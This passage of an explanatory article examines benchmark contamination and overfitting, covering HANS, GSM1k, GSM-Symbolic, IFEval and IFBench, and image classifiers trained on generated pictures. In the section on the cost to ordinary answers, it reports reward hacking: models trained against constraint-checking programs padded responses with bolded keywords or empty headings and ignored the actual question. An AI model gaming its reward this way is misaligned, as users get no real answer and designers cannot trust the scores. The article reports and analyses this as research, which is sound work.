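Much of that improvement probably comes from Liu and colleagues' selection of difficult pairs and use of human labels. The labels in their data were also harder to predict from the second sentence alone. A hypothesis-only classifier reached 41.6%, against 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of word patterns in GPT-3's output, but it does show that a model can score well on HANS even when its training data contains artefacts.

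A model's average HANS score can also rise just because it answers "non-entailment" more often, which improves its accuracy on the pairs where overlap misleads and lowers it on the others. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tried a correction method that raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 29% to 62% but cut it from 99% to 72% on the rest, so the average rose by only three points.

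### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

Every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so the set can't show how a model handles sentences that share few words. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by sorting another dataset's pairs by the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the premise. When that share was above zero but below a fifth, BERT was right on 97% of the non-entailed pairs but only 56% of the entailed ones. BERT also used the reverse shortcut, treating a lack of shared words as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow. This fails on pairs like "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside".

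Rajaee and colleagues tested three correction methods. All three raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs, but none did much to reduce its reliance on the reverse shortcut. A developer who judged these methods by HANS alone would have counted them as successes and missed the remaining problem.

They also found that the original shortcut was narrower than its name suggests. BERT was right on 13% of non-entailed pairs when the overlap was complete, and on 83% when it was at least 80% but incomplete. A single new word in the second sentence could therefore be enough to avoid most of the error.

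Testers can add more diagnostic sets. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used HANS alongside a collection covering six shortcuts, including negation and biblical style. The first intervention against shortcuts in the training data lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%. Accuracy recovered as more interventions were added, reaching 62.3% with six. The experiment also used a language model to rewrite pairs, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had the complete overlap without entailment that HANS tests, so they included few of the counterexamples needed to discourage the rule.

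A hypothesis-only test is broader in one respect, because it can detect any clue in the second sentence that the classifier can learn, without the tester having to name the suspicious words in advance. But it can't detect the overlap rule, which requires both sentences, just as HANS can't detect the swimming-pool clue.

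## School arithmetic: rewriting a benchmark by hand

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can write a parallel test set, which replaces all of a benchmark's questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, and check whether models score lower on it. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote one for GSM8k, a popular test of arithmetic reasoning.

OpenAI published GSM8k in 2021. Its roughly 8,500 word problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and 1,319 of them form the test set. In one, the solver has to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week (624). The questions and answers are public, so they can easily end up in training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and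 colleagues created a new test of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, to find out how much this had inflated models' scores.

### Matching the old problems

Human authors wrote every problem. Each author saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. The instructions prohibited using chatbots or paraphrasing the examples. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price per share that would give him a profit of $24 ($44).

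The problem writers produced 2,108 drafts. After a review and an independent second solution, which had to agree with the writer's, 1,419 remained. A general quality audit removed another 44. The remaining drafts tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k problems, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so Zhang and colleagues dropped 170 more to match GSM8k's answer sizes. The project cost around $180,000, or about $150 per problem in the final set.

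Three checks compared the old GSM8k problems with the new GSM1k ones. In the first, people saw four problems from GSM8k and one from GSM1k and earned a reward for spotting the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so they could barely tell the two sets apart, if at all.

In the second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier. But results varied by about one problem around each average, so a test with only 14 people could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

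The third check used two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k. Each scored about the same on both sets. This is weak evidence, at least for GPT-2, because its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its score could hardly drop.

### The gaps

Before each question, Zhang and colleagues showed the model five worked examples from GSM8k's training set. They also repeated the test with eight examples from elsewhere and slightly different answer phrasing. The table gives accuracy with the standard prompt and the gap, in percentage points, with both prompts. The figures come from the paper's full results; one of its charts shows different drops for some models, such as 7.4 points for phi-2. Because of rounding, a gap can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores.

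| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (from Mistral) | 59.1% | 55.7% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
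| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2% | 49.2% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Xwin-Math-70B | 80.6% | 77.2% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The largest gap in the full results was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The frontier models of the time had almost no gap. When people read Claude 3 Opus's responses, it scored 95.5% on GSM8k and 95.2% on GSM1k. Under automatic scoring it appeared to do better on the new problems, mostly because that method took the last number in a response as the answer.

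Many of these gaps are not far above the noise. For a model that solves half the problems, chance in the choice of questions alone gives the gap a standard error of about 2 points. The gaps also depend on the prompt. All but one of the Phi, Xwin-Math and smaller Mistral gaps in the table shrank considerably with the second prompt, while the gap for an April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5. When Zhang and colleagues tried GSM8k examples in the second prompt's format, the results varied even with the choice of examples, so the differences between prompts may not simply come from GSM8k examples reminding a model of material it has memorised. They put more weight on gaps that recur across a family of models than on any single figure, which is sensible, although models in a family often share training data and so aren't independent cases.

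A model can also show a gap and still be able to do arithmetic. For example, phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' results. The models' developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But one version of Mistral-7B had a gap of only 0.9 points with the standard prompt in their results, which weakens this argument a little.

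### Did the models remember the questions?

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text that it has trained on. For each model, Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the average log-likelihood per character of the GSM8k test examples. For an example with c characters, this is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of characters allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

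Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, with a coefficient of 0.36 (p = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues call this figure a rank correlation in one place and a squared rank correlation in others. The relationship is fairly weak if 0.36 is the correlation itself and moderate if it is the square. They conclude that some models had partly memorised the test set, but that this probably doesn't fully explain the gaps.

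Some models were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22B gave GSM8k the lowest likelihood and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were similar (2.0 and 2.6 points). The Llemma models gave GSM8k a high likelihood but had minimal gaps. Their training data is public, and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in it, so a small amount of contamination doesn't necessarily raise a model's score.

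The exception most relevant to synthetic data is Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral-7B. Its gap was 7.2 points with the standard prompt and 7.4 with the other, but its likelihood was relatively low. Its developers used synthetic data to train a second model to judge individual solution steps, then used that model to provide rewards while training Math-Shepherd. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have leaked information about the correct reasoning for GSM8k problems even if the problems were never in the data. They add that a gap could also arise less directly, if developers collect training data that resembles the benchmark or train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best on GSM8k.

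### What the Phi models learned from

The Phi models came out of an effort at Microsoft to train small models on textbook-quality text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of them, phi-1, which writes Python code. Most of its training data was existing code, about six billion tokens that a classifier had selected for educational value. The synthetic part was about one billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

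Later Phi models relied more on synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5 as trained without any web data. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues write in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, learning to reproduce its abilities, and that synthetic data makes up most of phi-4's training data.

The synthetic data did teach phi-1.5 arithmetic. A version trained only on filtered web text scored below 3% on the mathematics test in its developers' report, while the ordinary phi-1.5 solved 27% of GSM1k's new problems. The two tests differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

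The Phi gaps can't be clearly attributed to synthetic data, because Mistral's smaller models and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (6.2 points) also have gaps, and Zhang and colleagues don't link those to synthetic training data. They also don't describe Xwin-Math's training data, so its gaps aren't evidence either way. They suspect that benchmark questions leaked into the training data of the most overfit models.

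### When an imitation becomes a copy

For models like Phi, contamination and overfitting to synthetic data can be hard to separate even in principle. If a developer asks GPT-4 for more problems like the one about James's letters, GPT-4 might reproduce the original word for word, or reword it and keep the numbers. Both are contamination. It might also write about Maria, who sends a five-page letter to each of three friends once a week. The answer is 780 instead of 624, but the steps are the same. Or it might write a problem about baking that shares only GSM8k's general style with the original. The baking problem is ordinary synthetic data, and Maria's falls somewhere between that and contamination.

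Developers often remove training text that shares long sequences of words with a benchmark, which catches exact copies but can miss reworded ones. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports contamination in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples generated by a GPT model, and notes that phi-1's developers had also found subtle contamination in model-written data. It warns that such cases may become more common as developers train on more generated text.

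The likelihood measure doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. A model trained on thousands of close imitations of GSM8k would probably also assign higher probability to the real questions, even if none of them were in its training data.

GSM1k is also limited as a test for patterns learned from synthetic data, because its problems are so similar to GSM8k's that people could hardly tell them apart. Suppose a model had learned from synthetic imitations that every number in a question is needed for the answer. If that is true in GSM8k, it is probably true in GSM1k too, so the model's score would barely change. A parallel test set is therefore much better at revealing memorized questions than shortcuts that work throughout the genre, and a model that scores equally well on both sets may still depend on such a shortcut.

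A large gap is also ambiguous. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k might be harder in some unmatched respect, or that a model might have overfitted to surface conventions of GSM8k that GSM1k lacks. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities from memorisation. The paper proposes first training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does little better than chance, the matching worked, and if it does much better, the features it uses show where the sets differ.

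*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a test for experimenters who control the training data. A language model rewords the GSM8k test questions without changing their numbers or answers, and 660 of the reworded questions go into the training data while the other 659 stay out. Since both halves come from the same source, familiarity with the style should help equally with each, so a clear difference in scores would suggest that the trained model had memorized the leaked questions.

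### The Phi developers' own checks

Phi's developers were aware of these problems. Gunasekar and colleagues tested phi-1 on HumanEval, where a model completes Python functions from written descriptions. The model scored 29% before its final training stage and 50.6% after it. That stage used about 180 million tokens of exercises in the same format, generated by GPT-3.5. The gain may have come from better programming ability, familiarity with the format, or near copies of the test problems among the exercises.

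They also expected GPT-3.5 to repeat itself if they just asked for textbooks and exercises, so they specified the topic and audience of each textbook and restricted the names of the functions in the exercises. They removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and wrote 50 unconventional coding problems as an additional test.

Unconventional problems test for synthetic patterns better than a close imitation of HumanEval would, because they are less likely to resemble the exercises. But with only 50 problems, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is 7 percentage points, so a gap as small as phi-2's on GSM1k would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

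Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12, American mathematics contests taken by more than 150,000 students. The contests took place after the researchers had finished collecting training data. They ran the test only after fixing all the settings for training the final model, so they could not have tuned it to the results. Over four versions of the contest, phi-4 scored higher on average than similar-sized models and some much larger ones. A few models that write out long chains of reasoning also did well. One of them, QwQ, averaged 124.5 points out of 150 but used much more computation per question.

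Abdin and colleagues conclude that phi-4's high score on MATH, an older set of contest problems, is not due to overfitting or contamination. The dates of the new contests rule out copies of their questions in the training data, unless the contests reused old ones. The argument against overfitting is weaker, because phi-4 was trained heavily on contest problems, and a shortcut that works on such problems in general would also have helped with the new ones. The researchers also compared phi-4 with other models, not with its own score on older contests of equal difficulty, so the result doesn't measure any difference between its scores on old and new contests.

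### New numbers in old problems

Hiring people to write problems is slow and expensive, but a program can produce variants of existing ones at almost no cost. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign that language models have limited reasoning abilities.

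The main dispute is whether the drops are real. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 scores on the variants with the original score and found a significant difference for nearly every model. Their test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Critics proposed a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores, and under that test the differences are not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this but don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

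*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models. It used a statistical method that gives each of the 100 questions its own level of difficulty, because the 50 variants of a confusing question will all tend to be confusing. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers corrected for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

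phi-2 was one of the eight. Its drop persisted when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but it disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer. This suggests that phi-2 had trouble with the larger numbers and could still work out what to calculate. GSM1k's authors had tried to avoid the same problem by matching the sizes of the answers. For two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data.

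Even a real drop on template variants would mainly suggest that a model had memorised the numbers or wording of the original questions. The variants keep each question's structure, so a model that had learned the sequence of steps for the James problem could solve every version of it and still fail on a new kind of problem.

### Tests since 2024

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and GSM8k is now too easy to reveal much about stronger ones. By June 2024, the best models already had reported scores above 95%, which leaves little room for a gap. More recent tests have either altered GSM8k further or moved to harder mathematics.

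*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination measure called CoDeC to four small open models and found signs of contamination on 21.2% to 78.1% of the GSM8k examples, depending on the model. The researchers then redefined the arithmetic operators and changed the solutions to match, but kept the questions' wording and numbers. On this version, the figure was 0% for every model. They conclude that the models must have memorised the original text. The comparison is good evidence that the models had seen something close to GSM8k, but it can't show whether they had learned from GSM8k itself or from synthetic imitations of it, because the redefined operators make the solutions unlike those in either.

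Contest problems newer than a model's training data remain a popular alternative. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with training data up to July 2024 on the AIME, an American contest for strong school students. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. The researchers point to unfinished reasoning as the cause, although such a drop also looks like a classic sign of contamination. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it correctly answered every new problem it finished. They suspect that the 2025 problems were harder or less familiar.

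The researchers did find a trace of memorisation. On the old problems, the model gave the right answer in 6.6% of the cases where it never finished reasoning, and this never happened on the new ones. But how often the model finishes may also depend on memorisation, since a model that has partly memorised a solution could reach the end more easily. To rule that out, the researchers would need older problems of the same difficulty that the model had never seen.

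## Instruction following: new kinds of constraint

The parallel tests of arithmetic used new questions of the same kind. In 2025, researchers instead introduced new kinds of instruction to test how well models follow precise instructions about the form of an answer, another skill that developers often teach with synthetic data. They kept the task and the scoring method the same.

A chatbot user may want a product description in fewer than 100 words, or a summary in exactly three paragraphs. Such a requirement is called a constraint. Short programs can check many constraints, so these are easy to test and equally easy to train on.

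### IFEval's 25 templates

The standard test is Google's IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It uses 25 constraint templates, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a given number of times, an answer entirely in lower case, or a fixed closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts asks for something ordinary, such as an essay or an email, and adds one or more of these constraints.

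Zhou and colleagues had a language model rephrase the prompts and then edited them by hand. If every prompt had used a template's exact wording, a high score might only have meant that a model was good with that wording. Rephrasing guards against this form of overfitting, but not against training on the 25 requirements themselves.

One IFEval template reads "In your entire response, refrain from the use of any commas." A program can check this just by searching the response for a comma. Other checks are more fragile. If a model puts a required closing phrase in bold, the formatting symbols can break an exact match. IFEval therefore has a strict score, based on the response as it stands, and a loose score, which also accepts a response if it passes with the bold markers, the first line or the last line removed. The loose score can wrongly accept a response, since removing a line may bring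 an overlong answer under its word limit.

### Training prompts from the same list

Developers soon used the 25 templates to generate training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) documents this for a model with 340 billion parameters. More than 98% of the data used to turn the model from a raw text predictor into an assistant was synthetic. To teach instruction following, NVIDIA took synthetic prompts such as "Write an essay about machine learning" and used hand-written templates to add a random constraint from IFEval's list, such as a requirement for three paragraphs. In some versions the constraint applied to the rest of the conversation, and in others the user asked for a revision of the previous answer.

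Several models then responded to each prompt, and a Python program checked the responses. A response that met the constraint became the preferred example in a pair, and one that failed became the rejected example. Nemotron trained on such pairs, along with pairs on many other subjects, over several rounds.

In one of those rounds, its strict IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 78.2%. Its final score was 79.9%, slightly above the 77.1% that NVIDIA lists for a version of GPT-4. The figures don't show how much the IFEval-style prompts contributed, because the round with the large gain also improved its arithmetic and conversation scores, and an earlier round of preference training had barely changed the IFEval score.

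Like the invented problem about Maria's letters, these prompts put new content into a structure taken from the test. They were not copied from IFEval, so this is not contamination in the ordinary sense, but IFEval is still close to an in-distribution test for a model trained on them. A good score shows that the model can apply 25 familiar constraints to new requests, but it is little evidence that the model can follow a constraint it was not trained on.

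### IFBench's 58 new constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) measures how models handle unfamiliar constraints. The researchers, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, collected 58 new constraints for a test called IFBench. Some were constraints that language model users said they had tried, and the researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting, copying and formatting. They kept only constraints that a Python program could check.

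They attached most of these to user prompts held back from the public release of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The rest were self-contained tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7. People then checked that each constraint suited its prompt, because a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The test has 300 prompts, with up to two constraints each.

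One of the new constraints is "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter." A program can check it by splitting the response into words and comparing each word's first letter with the next one's. "Bees make honey" passes, and "Busy bees make honey" fails at the second word. The check is nearly as simple as searching for commas, but the constraint is much harder to obey because every word limits the choice of the next.

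TÜLU-3-8B, an open model from the same institute, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Its developers were among those who had generated synthetic data for instruction following. With 300 prompts, a score near 29% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance in the selection of prompts can't account for the 53.5-point gap. The larger models GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet also scored below 50% on IFBench.

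### Training on more varied constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues then tried to improve the score on new constraints by training on a wider range of constraints. They wrote 29 more for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. Each training prompt had up to five or six constraints, and they used a list of known conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the checking programs rewarded each response for the constraints it met.

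The table shows results for several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first four rows cover Llama-3.1-8B and TÜLU, which Ai2 built from it. The researchers started from an intermediate version of TÜLU, not the released one. The models marked "with reasoning" started as raw text predictors and learned to write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
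| TÜLU-3-8B, as released | 82.4% | 28.9% | 53.5 |
| TÜLU-3-8B, intermediate version | 81.1% | 25.5% | 55.6 |
| The same after varied training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after varied training, with reasoning | 88.2% | 54.1% | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% | 43.4 |
| The same after varied training | 89.1% | 45.9% | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after varied training, with reasoning | 87.8% | 53.7% | 34.1 |

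These figures come from the paper's tables. Its introduction gives 45.9% instead of 44.6% for the trained TÜLU, a difference well within the noise.

The IFBench gains are large, but the test was not entirely new to the trained models. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the training and test constraints as separate, yet both sets include the requirement to use a given keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence. Other constraints are very similar. Models must write one palindrome in training and ten in the test, and they must copy a passage located by character positions in training and by word positions in the test. All three of these test constraints concern words or copying, and TÜLU's biggest improvement was on IFBench's "words" group, from 7.0% to 48.1%. Part of that improvement may come from practice on nearly identical constraints, which doesn't affect the scores of the untrained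 models.

Three further experiments varied the intermediate TÜLU model's training data. Pyatkin and colleagues present most of these results as charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

In the first, they trained on all 29 new constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the number of IFEval constraints made much less difference to the IFBench score. Training on a test's own templates thus raised the score on that test more than the general skill.

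The second experiment kept the templates but changed the numbers in them. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the training prompts used values between 20 and 40 and the test used values between 1 and 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test's consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. The result resembles that of the letter puzzles, where a model trained on one length failed on others, but here the loss was only partial.

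The result with sentence limits has another possible explanation. Many ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so a model can satisfy "at most 30 sentences" even if the instruction has no effect on its output. Training examples like that would teach little about limits of any size. Training on limits of 1 to 20 sentences and testing on limits of 20 to 40 would help separate the two explanations.

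In the third experiment, the researchers left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Omitting the constraints on length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most. Omitting those on upper and lower case or on format hardly mattered, and the model still reached about 90%. Before this training, the model already scored 94.2% on format but only 68.6% on length, so it had little left to learn about format. The results are therefore better evidence of which skills needed practice than of which ones transfer from other constraints.

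### How much of the gap is difficulty

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the low IFBench scores that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, and they did not match the two tests for difficulty, as the GSM1k researchers had tried to do. Most people would fail some of the new constraints, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables while answering a real question. Even a model that had never seen IFEval's templates might well score much lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

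The experiment with number ranges is the best evidence for overfitting. All the models were tested on the same prompts and only their training data differed, so difficulty can't explain the differences in their scores. The experiment with 5 to 25 familiar constraints has the same advantage. Both show that training on IFEval's list makes the IFEval score overstate a model's skill at following constraints, but neither shows how much of TÜLU's 53.5 points came from this effect.

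A comparison of two training methods supports the same conclusion. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the intermediate TÜLU model on the same prompts, using either reinforcement learning or pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 10.0 points higher on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints (89.7% against 79.7%). Most of that advantage did not carry over to IFBench, where the difference was only 1.3 points (30.6% against 29.3%), which is within the noise.

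The rankings also differ between the tests. After varied training, TÜLU beat the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B by 4 points on IFEval but lost to it by 9.5 on IFBench. If IFBench were simply a harder IFEval, the same model should usually do better on both. However, reasoning complicates this comparison, since planning an answer may help most with the hardest constraints.

Other results suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. TÜLU's gap was still 47.6 points after training on 54 types of constraint, some almost identical to the test's, so narrow training data can hardly be the whole cause. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored 71.7% on IFBench when it had to rewrite an existing answer to fit a constraint, but 45.9% when it had to answer and obey the constraint at once, even though the constraints were no more familiar in the rewriting version. But the raw Qwen2.5-7B model showed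 no such improvement after similar training, so this may not be general.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's. Developers' use of IFEval's templates inflated IFEval scores, but an unknown and possibly large part of the gap comes from the new constraints being harder. A better estimate of the inflation would need new constraints as hard as the old ones, or a model that was certainly not trained on either list.

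### The cost in ordinary answers

The varied training made TÜLU worse at general conversation. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the quality of chat responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its arithmetic and general knowledge declined only slightly. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the underlying request, leaving aside the constraint. Responses from before the training scored higher.

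This happens because the checking programs test only whether a response meets its constraints, not whether it answers the question. One training prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the price. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend.

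As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model to score the general quality of each response. A response that met a constraint received a bonus of 1 if its quality score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 and the IFEval score was still 86.1%, but the IFBench score dropped to 30%, only 4.5 points above its level before any of this training. The run used different settings from the main one, so the quality score may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the drop raises the possibility that much of the original gain on new constraints depended on the model neglecting the question.

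In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a separate experiment at AI21 Labs, an AI company. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, and its IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%. Its scores on two tests with richer instructions, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, fell slightly, by 1.8 and 0.8 points. The responses also became much shorter. On prompts set aside from training, the median length fell from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 with more training. Some responses from late in training consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times.

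Goldstein and colleagues also built their own training set, in which most of the reward depends on whether each section of a document covers the requested content. The same model trained on this set did not collapse in this way, but it gained 39.9 points on their benchmark, only 0.8 on IFBench, and less than a point on each of the other two. Each training set mainly improved performance on tests that resembled it, so variety alone evidently doesn't make a model good at constraints in general.

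### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have since risen substantially. The *IFBench* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 76.5%. Pyatkin and colleagues had found that Qwen3-32B, an earlier Alibaba model of similar size, scored below 50%. The gap between Qwen3.5-27B's IFEval and IFBench scores can be at most 23.5 points, less than half of TÜLU's. But the model probably still scores higher on IFEval, since some models with only 2 billion parameters already scored above 80% on it in 2025.

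Training on the released constraints could explain part of the rise. It added 16 points for Goldstein and colleagues and 19 for Pyatkin and colleagues. But none of the trained models in the table got above 55%, so training on the 29 constraints was not enough to bring models of that size near 76.5%. Larger models might gain more from the same data, and models have also become better at reasoning before they answer. The 58 test constraints have also been public since 2025, and a developer could generate training prompts from them, as NVIDIA did from IFEval's. It isn't possible to tell from a score alone whether Alibaba did so.

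Developers have a reason to try. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, added IFBench to its widely quoted Intelligence Index in 2025, according to Ai2. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes the test as measuring generalization to "out-of-domain constraints", but the constraints stop being out-of-domain for a model once its developers train on them.

Models still have difficulty with newer kinds of constraint. On the benchmark that Goldstein and colleagues built, no model tested scored above 0.85 when the constraints applied to a whole document, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, the same as GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model. This tie makes it hard to treat the scores as a plain measure of ability, and a language model that agreed only moderately well with human judges did some of the marking.

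### One layout for every answer

Synthetic data that contains no constraints can also weaken instruction following. Chen and colleagues found this with uniform question-and-answer pairs, and they call the cause pattern overfitting. Training on one form of answer shifted the model's output probabilities towards that form, which left the model less able to use another when a user asked for it.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is unlearning, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability that the model gives to the synthetic pairs. The pairs contain useful knowledge as well as the unwanted layout, so a careless procedure could remove both. They report that their procedure restored instruction following and kept the benchmark gains, using relatively little compute.

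The method requires a developer to know which training examples contain the pattern. Identifying them is easy when the GPT-4 pairs are in a separate collection, but much harder once unlabeled generated text has spread through a web-scale dataset.

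## Image classifiers trained on generated pictures

The IFBench gap was difficult to interpret because the new constraints were also harder. Image classification largely avoids this problem because labelled photographs are plentiful. Researchers can train one copy of a network on photographs and another on generated pictures, test both on the same photographs, and attribute any large difference to the training data.

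### Thirteen generators and one set of photographs

Text-to-image generators, which produce a picture from a written prompt, have become far more realistic since 2022, but Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that their pictures have become worse training data. The researchers chose 200 classes, such as goldfish, teapots and school buses, from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used each of thirteen openly available generators to produce 500 pictures per class. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on each generator's 100,000 pictures and tested it on new pictures from that generator and on 10,000 real ImageNet photographs. The table gives nine of the results.

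| Generator of the training pictures | Year | Accuracy on its own new pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% | 34.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 51.6% | 30.5% | 21.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 83.2% | 30.5% | 52.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 2023 | 99.2% | 10.3% | 88.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6% | 39.4% | 53.2 |
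| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 97.6% | 15.0% | 82.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3% | 24.7% | 68.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% | 88.0 |

The same network trained on real photographs scored 73.0% on the real test. Of the thirteen classifiers trained on generated pictures, the three that scored highest on pictures from their own generator scored lowest on real photographs. A developer who chose a generator by the in-distribution test would have picked the one with the second-lowest accuracy on real photographs.

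Adamkiewicz and colleagues don't state which prompts these accuracies are for, but the prompts were almost certainly plain class names. The researchers reused the class-name pictures for locating and outlining objects, and those results are in the same table. They also describe the same downward trend for class-name prompts.

Part of each gap arises because generated pictures are easy to recognise, and even a network trained on photographs did comparatively well on them. The shortfall from the 73.0% achieved by training on photographs is a better measure, since the test is the same and only the training pictures differ. This shortfall was 27.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 63.1 for Qwen-Image. Random selection of photographs adds a standard error of at most half a point, and the network was evidently able to do the task when trained on photographs.

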